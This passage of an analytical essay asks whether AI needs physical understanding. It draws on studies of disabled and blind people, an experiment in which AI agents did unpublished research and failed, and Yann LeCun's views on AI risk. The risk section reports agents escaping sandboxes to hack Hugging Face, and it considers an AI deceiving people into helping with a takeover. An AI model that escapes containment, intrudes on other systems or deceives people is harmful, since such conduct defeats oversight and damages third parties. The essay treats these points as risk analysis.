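| Arm actions, shown as dots | 10 | 14 |
| Leg actions, shown as dots | 18 | 17 |
| The same arm actions, shown in ordinary video | 19.9 | 19.5 |

The people without typical arms had difficulty only with arm actions shown as dots. Vannuscorps and Caramazza conclude that silent imitation helps when the picture is poor but is otherwise unnecessary. When they had tested only five of the eight people, they thought imitation was unnecessary even with the dots, so a small sample can hide an effect of the body.

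People who are blind from birth lack a major source of information about the physical world. *The role of vision in the acquisition of words* compared parents' reports on 40 blind children with reports on 6,574 sighted children. The blind children's vocabularies were about half a year behind on average, though some were not behind at all. By adulthood, blind people speak fluently and know a good deal about things they have never seen. In *Shared understanding of color among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Aheimer and colleagues, 2021), people blind from birth knew as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why, according to a summary by the National Eye Institute (2021). In *The Understanding of Visual Metaphors by the Congenitally Blind*, people blind from birth also did as well as sighted people with metaphors that describe understanding as seeing.

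Early blindness may impair some spatial abilities. *Early visual experience influences haptic cross-sectioning ability* reports that people blind from early life did worse than sighted people at feeling a solid shape and choosing the matching cross-section from four options. The researchers think the blind participants had trouble relating the solid to its cross-section, and that differences in short-term memory may have contributed. However, *Adults’ spatial scaling of tactile maps* notes that most research has found people blind from early life about as good at spatial tasks as sighted people, often because they rely on words or remembered movements rather than mental pictures.

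These studies are strong evidence that people don't need physical skill to reason well. They are much weaker evidence that people can reason well without physical understanding, because the people in them have it. A child with spinal muscular atrophy has spent years watching other people pour, drop and stack things, and a blind child has handled them. Both also have brains that evolved in animals that moved. Even a child who can move only her eyebrows can act on the world through other people, much as Ma and Narayanan's imaginary internet agent acts through a human helper. If she signals for a toy and an adult fetches it, she learns that her signal had an effect.

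Researchers couldn't raise a person without any senses or means of acting, so the human cases can't show whether a mind could do without both, and AI models are the closest available test.

### What models have done without bodies

AI models have made their most impressive progress in mathematics, where recent breakthroughs on long-standing open problems led Wang and colleagues to compare the latest systems with highly skilled human researchers. Models have also done well at software. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes how an agent (an AI model that uses tools to work through a long task by itself) built and released an iPhone app. Other agents have beaten human experts at narrow, automatically scored research tasks, such as making a small language model train faster. OpenAI has advertised that its model GPT-5.6 Sol saved researchers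 several weeks by helping to train a smaller model. Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81-page technical document on the model doesn't mention this.

Most research has no automatic score, because part of the work is deciding what to try and what would count as an answer. Kirgis and colleagues tested this kind of research.

1. They took the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but had not yet made public. The agents therefore couldn't look up the answers.
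2. They gave each question to an agent running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, further credit for experiments, and access to the internet.
3. The original researchers reviewed the agent's paper as they would review a conference submission.

One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect when tabular data no longer resemble a model's training data.

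The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired crashing computers and ran hundreds of experiments. People stepped in only to fix a bug in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. But the original researchers rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. When the team repeated the table question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, that agent failed in much the same way.

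Two papers are a very small sample. The reviewers also knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had spent months developing their own answers. Some of the lead researchers are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself out of control, which they say could have influenced the design. But bias is unlikely to explain the rejections, because each agent also had an AI reviewer that saw only its finished paper and never recommended acceptance in 15 rounds of revision.

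### Why the agents failed

The agent working on personas planned 42 hours of open-ended exploration but settled on a method after five. Both agents gave up their most ambitious ideas within ten hours, after small experiments on artificial or hand-picked data. When reviewers criticised the design, the agents added caveats instead of starting again. They finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent, and their papers exceeded the conference's page limit.

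Kirgis and colleagues attribute the failures to poor judgement about what makes good research, a lack of creativity when a design failed, reluctance to abandon a bad approach, a poor sense of time and resources, and a tendency to lose track of instructions. None of these is obviously a failure to understand the physical world. Losing track of instructions looks like a memory problem, since the software had to compress the record of a long project to make room for new work.

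LeCun could reply that the agents failed because they couldn't predict the results of their actions. A good model of the project would have predicted that a tiny experiment could not settle the question. This diagnosis is reasonable, but such a model would have to represent data, experiments and reviewers, and it is hard to see how an agent could learn about those from videos of falling objects.

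Kirgis and colleagues also cite a test in which leading models played a complex board game. The models could write down what they had learned, but they were no better at the game after 30 attempts. A board game requires hardly any physical understanding, so this result fits Sutton's complaint that language models don't learn from experience better than it fits LeCun's complaint about physical understanding. Li and colleagues' finding that models' basic and advanced abilities are only weakly related also gives no reason to attribute the models' failures to poor physical understanding.

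Training may be part of the explanation, since developers can't check research as reliably as programs can check proofs. The AI reviewers noticed many of the same faults as the human experts, but gave minor faults as much weight as serious ones. If such a reviewer can recognise good research, developers could use its verdicts to train better agents. But both papers were bad, so nobody knows whether the reviewers can tell good work from bad or would reject any paper they were given.

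Both research questions were about software, so the test was unlikely to expose a weakness in physical understanding. A fairer test of premise 3 would use unpublished questions from engineering or experimental biology, where a researcher has to predict how materials and equipment will behave. If agents did much worse on these than on equally difficult software questions, and training on video or robot data narrowed the gap, a lack of physical understanding would be a likely cause of the gap.

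### Harm through computers

LeCun told an audience at Sciences Po in Paris on 16 September 2026 that language models are "very limited in their capabilities" and not a viable path to human-like intelligence, according to Alliancy's French-language article *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026). In the reporter's summary, he also doubts that they could endanger humanity, because only an AI superior to people could pose the dangers that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, describes, and they are far from that.

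A program can do serious damage without being better than people at most things, so the argument's weakest step is its assumption that only a superior intelligence can do great harm. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents' lack of physical skill didn't prevent this, because breaking into a computer system is a software task.

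LeCun blames poor containment. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. He called the sandboxes, the closed environments meant to hold the agents, "leaky and horribly designed" and said such incidents are "totally preventable". The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, likewise holds OpenAI's management responsible.

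LeCun may well be right about the cause, but his answer explains who was at fault without addressing what the agents could do. If only a badly designed sandbox kept the agents out of another company's computers, they were already capable of causing harm. He also says many AI companies lack a basic understanding of cybersecurity. If so, similar accidents are likely to happen again, even though better engineering could prevent them.

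In a lecture at Brown University, LeCun criticized agents for acting without being able to predict the consequences, which he said "might be dangerous". An agent that can't foresee what its actions will do may be bad at carrying out a long plan against people's interests, but it is also more likely to break something by accident. Weak physical understanding could therefore make a deliberate takeover less likely without making agents safe.

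The Hugging Face attack is still very far from a threat to human survival. Many of the worst scenarios, such as the release of a dangerous virus, involve physical work that a language model can't do by itself. It would need robots or people. It could pay or deceive people into helping, but each person involved would make it more likely that someone notices and stops the plan. The lack of a body will become less of an obstacle as robots improve.

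LeCun accepts that AI will probably surpass human intelligence eventually, though not within three years, according to Alliancy. The reporter adds that if LeCun is right that world models will get there, they are the technology to worry about. LeCun would regulate uses of AI, such as medicine and transport, under existing rules, but not the technology itself. Those rules would do little about agents that escape from a developer's sandbox before they are deployed.

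### Office work, manual work and forecasts

A lack of physical skill is unlikely to be what keeps AI from doing most office work, since people can reason without using their hands and models have done advanced mathematics without bodies. The experiment by Kirgis and colleagues suggests that the main obstacles are judgement, memory and the ability to start again after a failure. Office tasks whose results can be checked quickly, such as writing a program to a clear specification, should therefore be easier to automate than deciding which program is worth writing. Even experts find it hard to predict which tasks will be easier to automate. Before the experiment, nine of the 11 collaborators who answered the question wrongly expected the agents to get stuck on technical errors.

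LeCun rejects the claim that AI will eliminate 20 per cent of jobs, according to Axios' *AI godfather Yann LeCun's blunt advice for the AI age* (2026). Karpathy's guess that people could do only 10 to 20 per cent of the economy's work from home gives this view some support. If he is right, AI could replace a fifth of all work only by taking over everything people could do from home, or by making progress on physical work too. The comparison is rough because most jobs mix different tasks, and an employer may cut jobs after automating only some of those tasks.

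Manual workers are better protected from automation for now, because robots are still too unreliable to leave alone in most homes. How long this will last is uncertain, and Narayanan's warning about false comfort applies. AI that is good at engineering could also speed up robotics by writing control software and running experiments, so AI's progress in office work may shorten how long that protection lasts.

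Forecasts of general AI depend heavily on whether the forecaster counts physical work. Suppose that someone gives AI a 60 per cent chance of being able to do nearly all office work by a certain year, and robots a 30 per cent chance of being able to do nearly all manual work. If "general" means both, the chance of general AI by that year can't be more than 30 per cent, however confident the forecaster is about offices. If the two developments were unrelated, it would be

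0.6 × 0.3 = 18 per cent.

The true figure should lie between 18 and 30 per cent, because progress in one makes progress in the other more likely. If "general" means only office work, the same forecaster's forecast is 60 per cent. Two people who agree completely about the technology can therefore give very different forecasts if they define "general" differently.

Some forecasts don't depend on physical work. LeCun said in June 2026 that there would be no "country of geniuses in a data center next year", as quoted in Observer's *How Yann LeCun’s Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today’s A.I. Race* (2026). Amodei's phrase describes researchers who work entirely on computers. The two rejected papers are evidence that LeCun is right about the date, but the agents' mistakes give little support to his explanation that language models fall short because they don't understand the physical world.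 If the obstacles are judgement and memory, developers might overcome them without teaching a model anything about objects, and such a system could arrive while robots still handle objects poorly.
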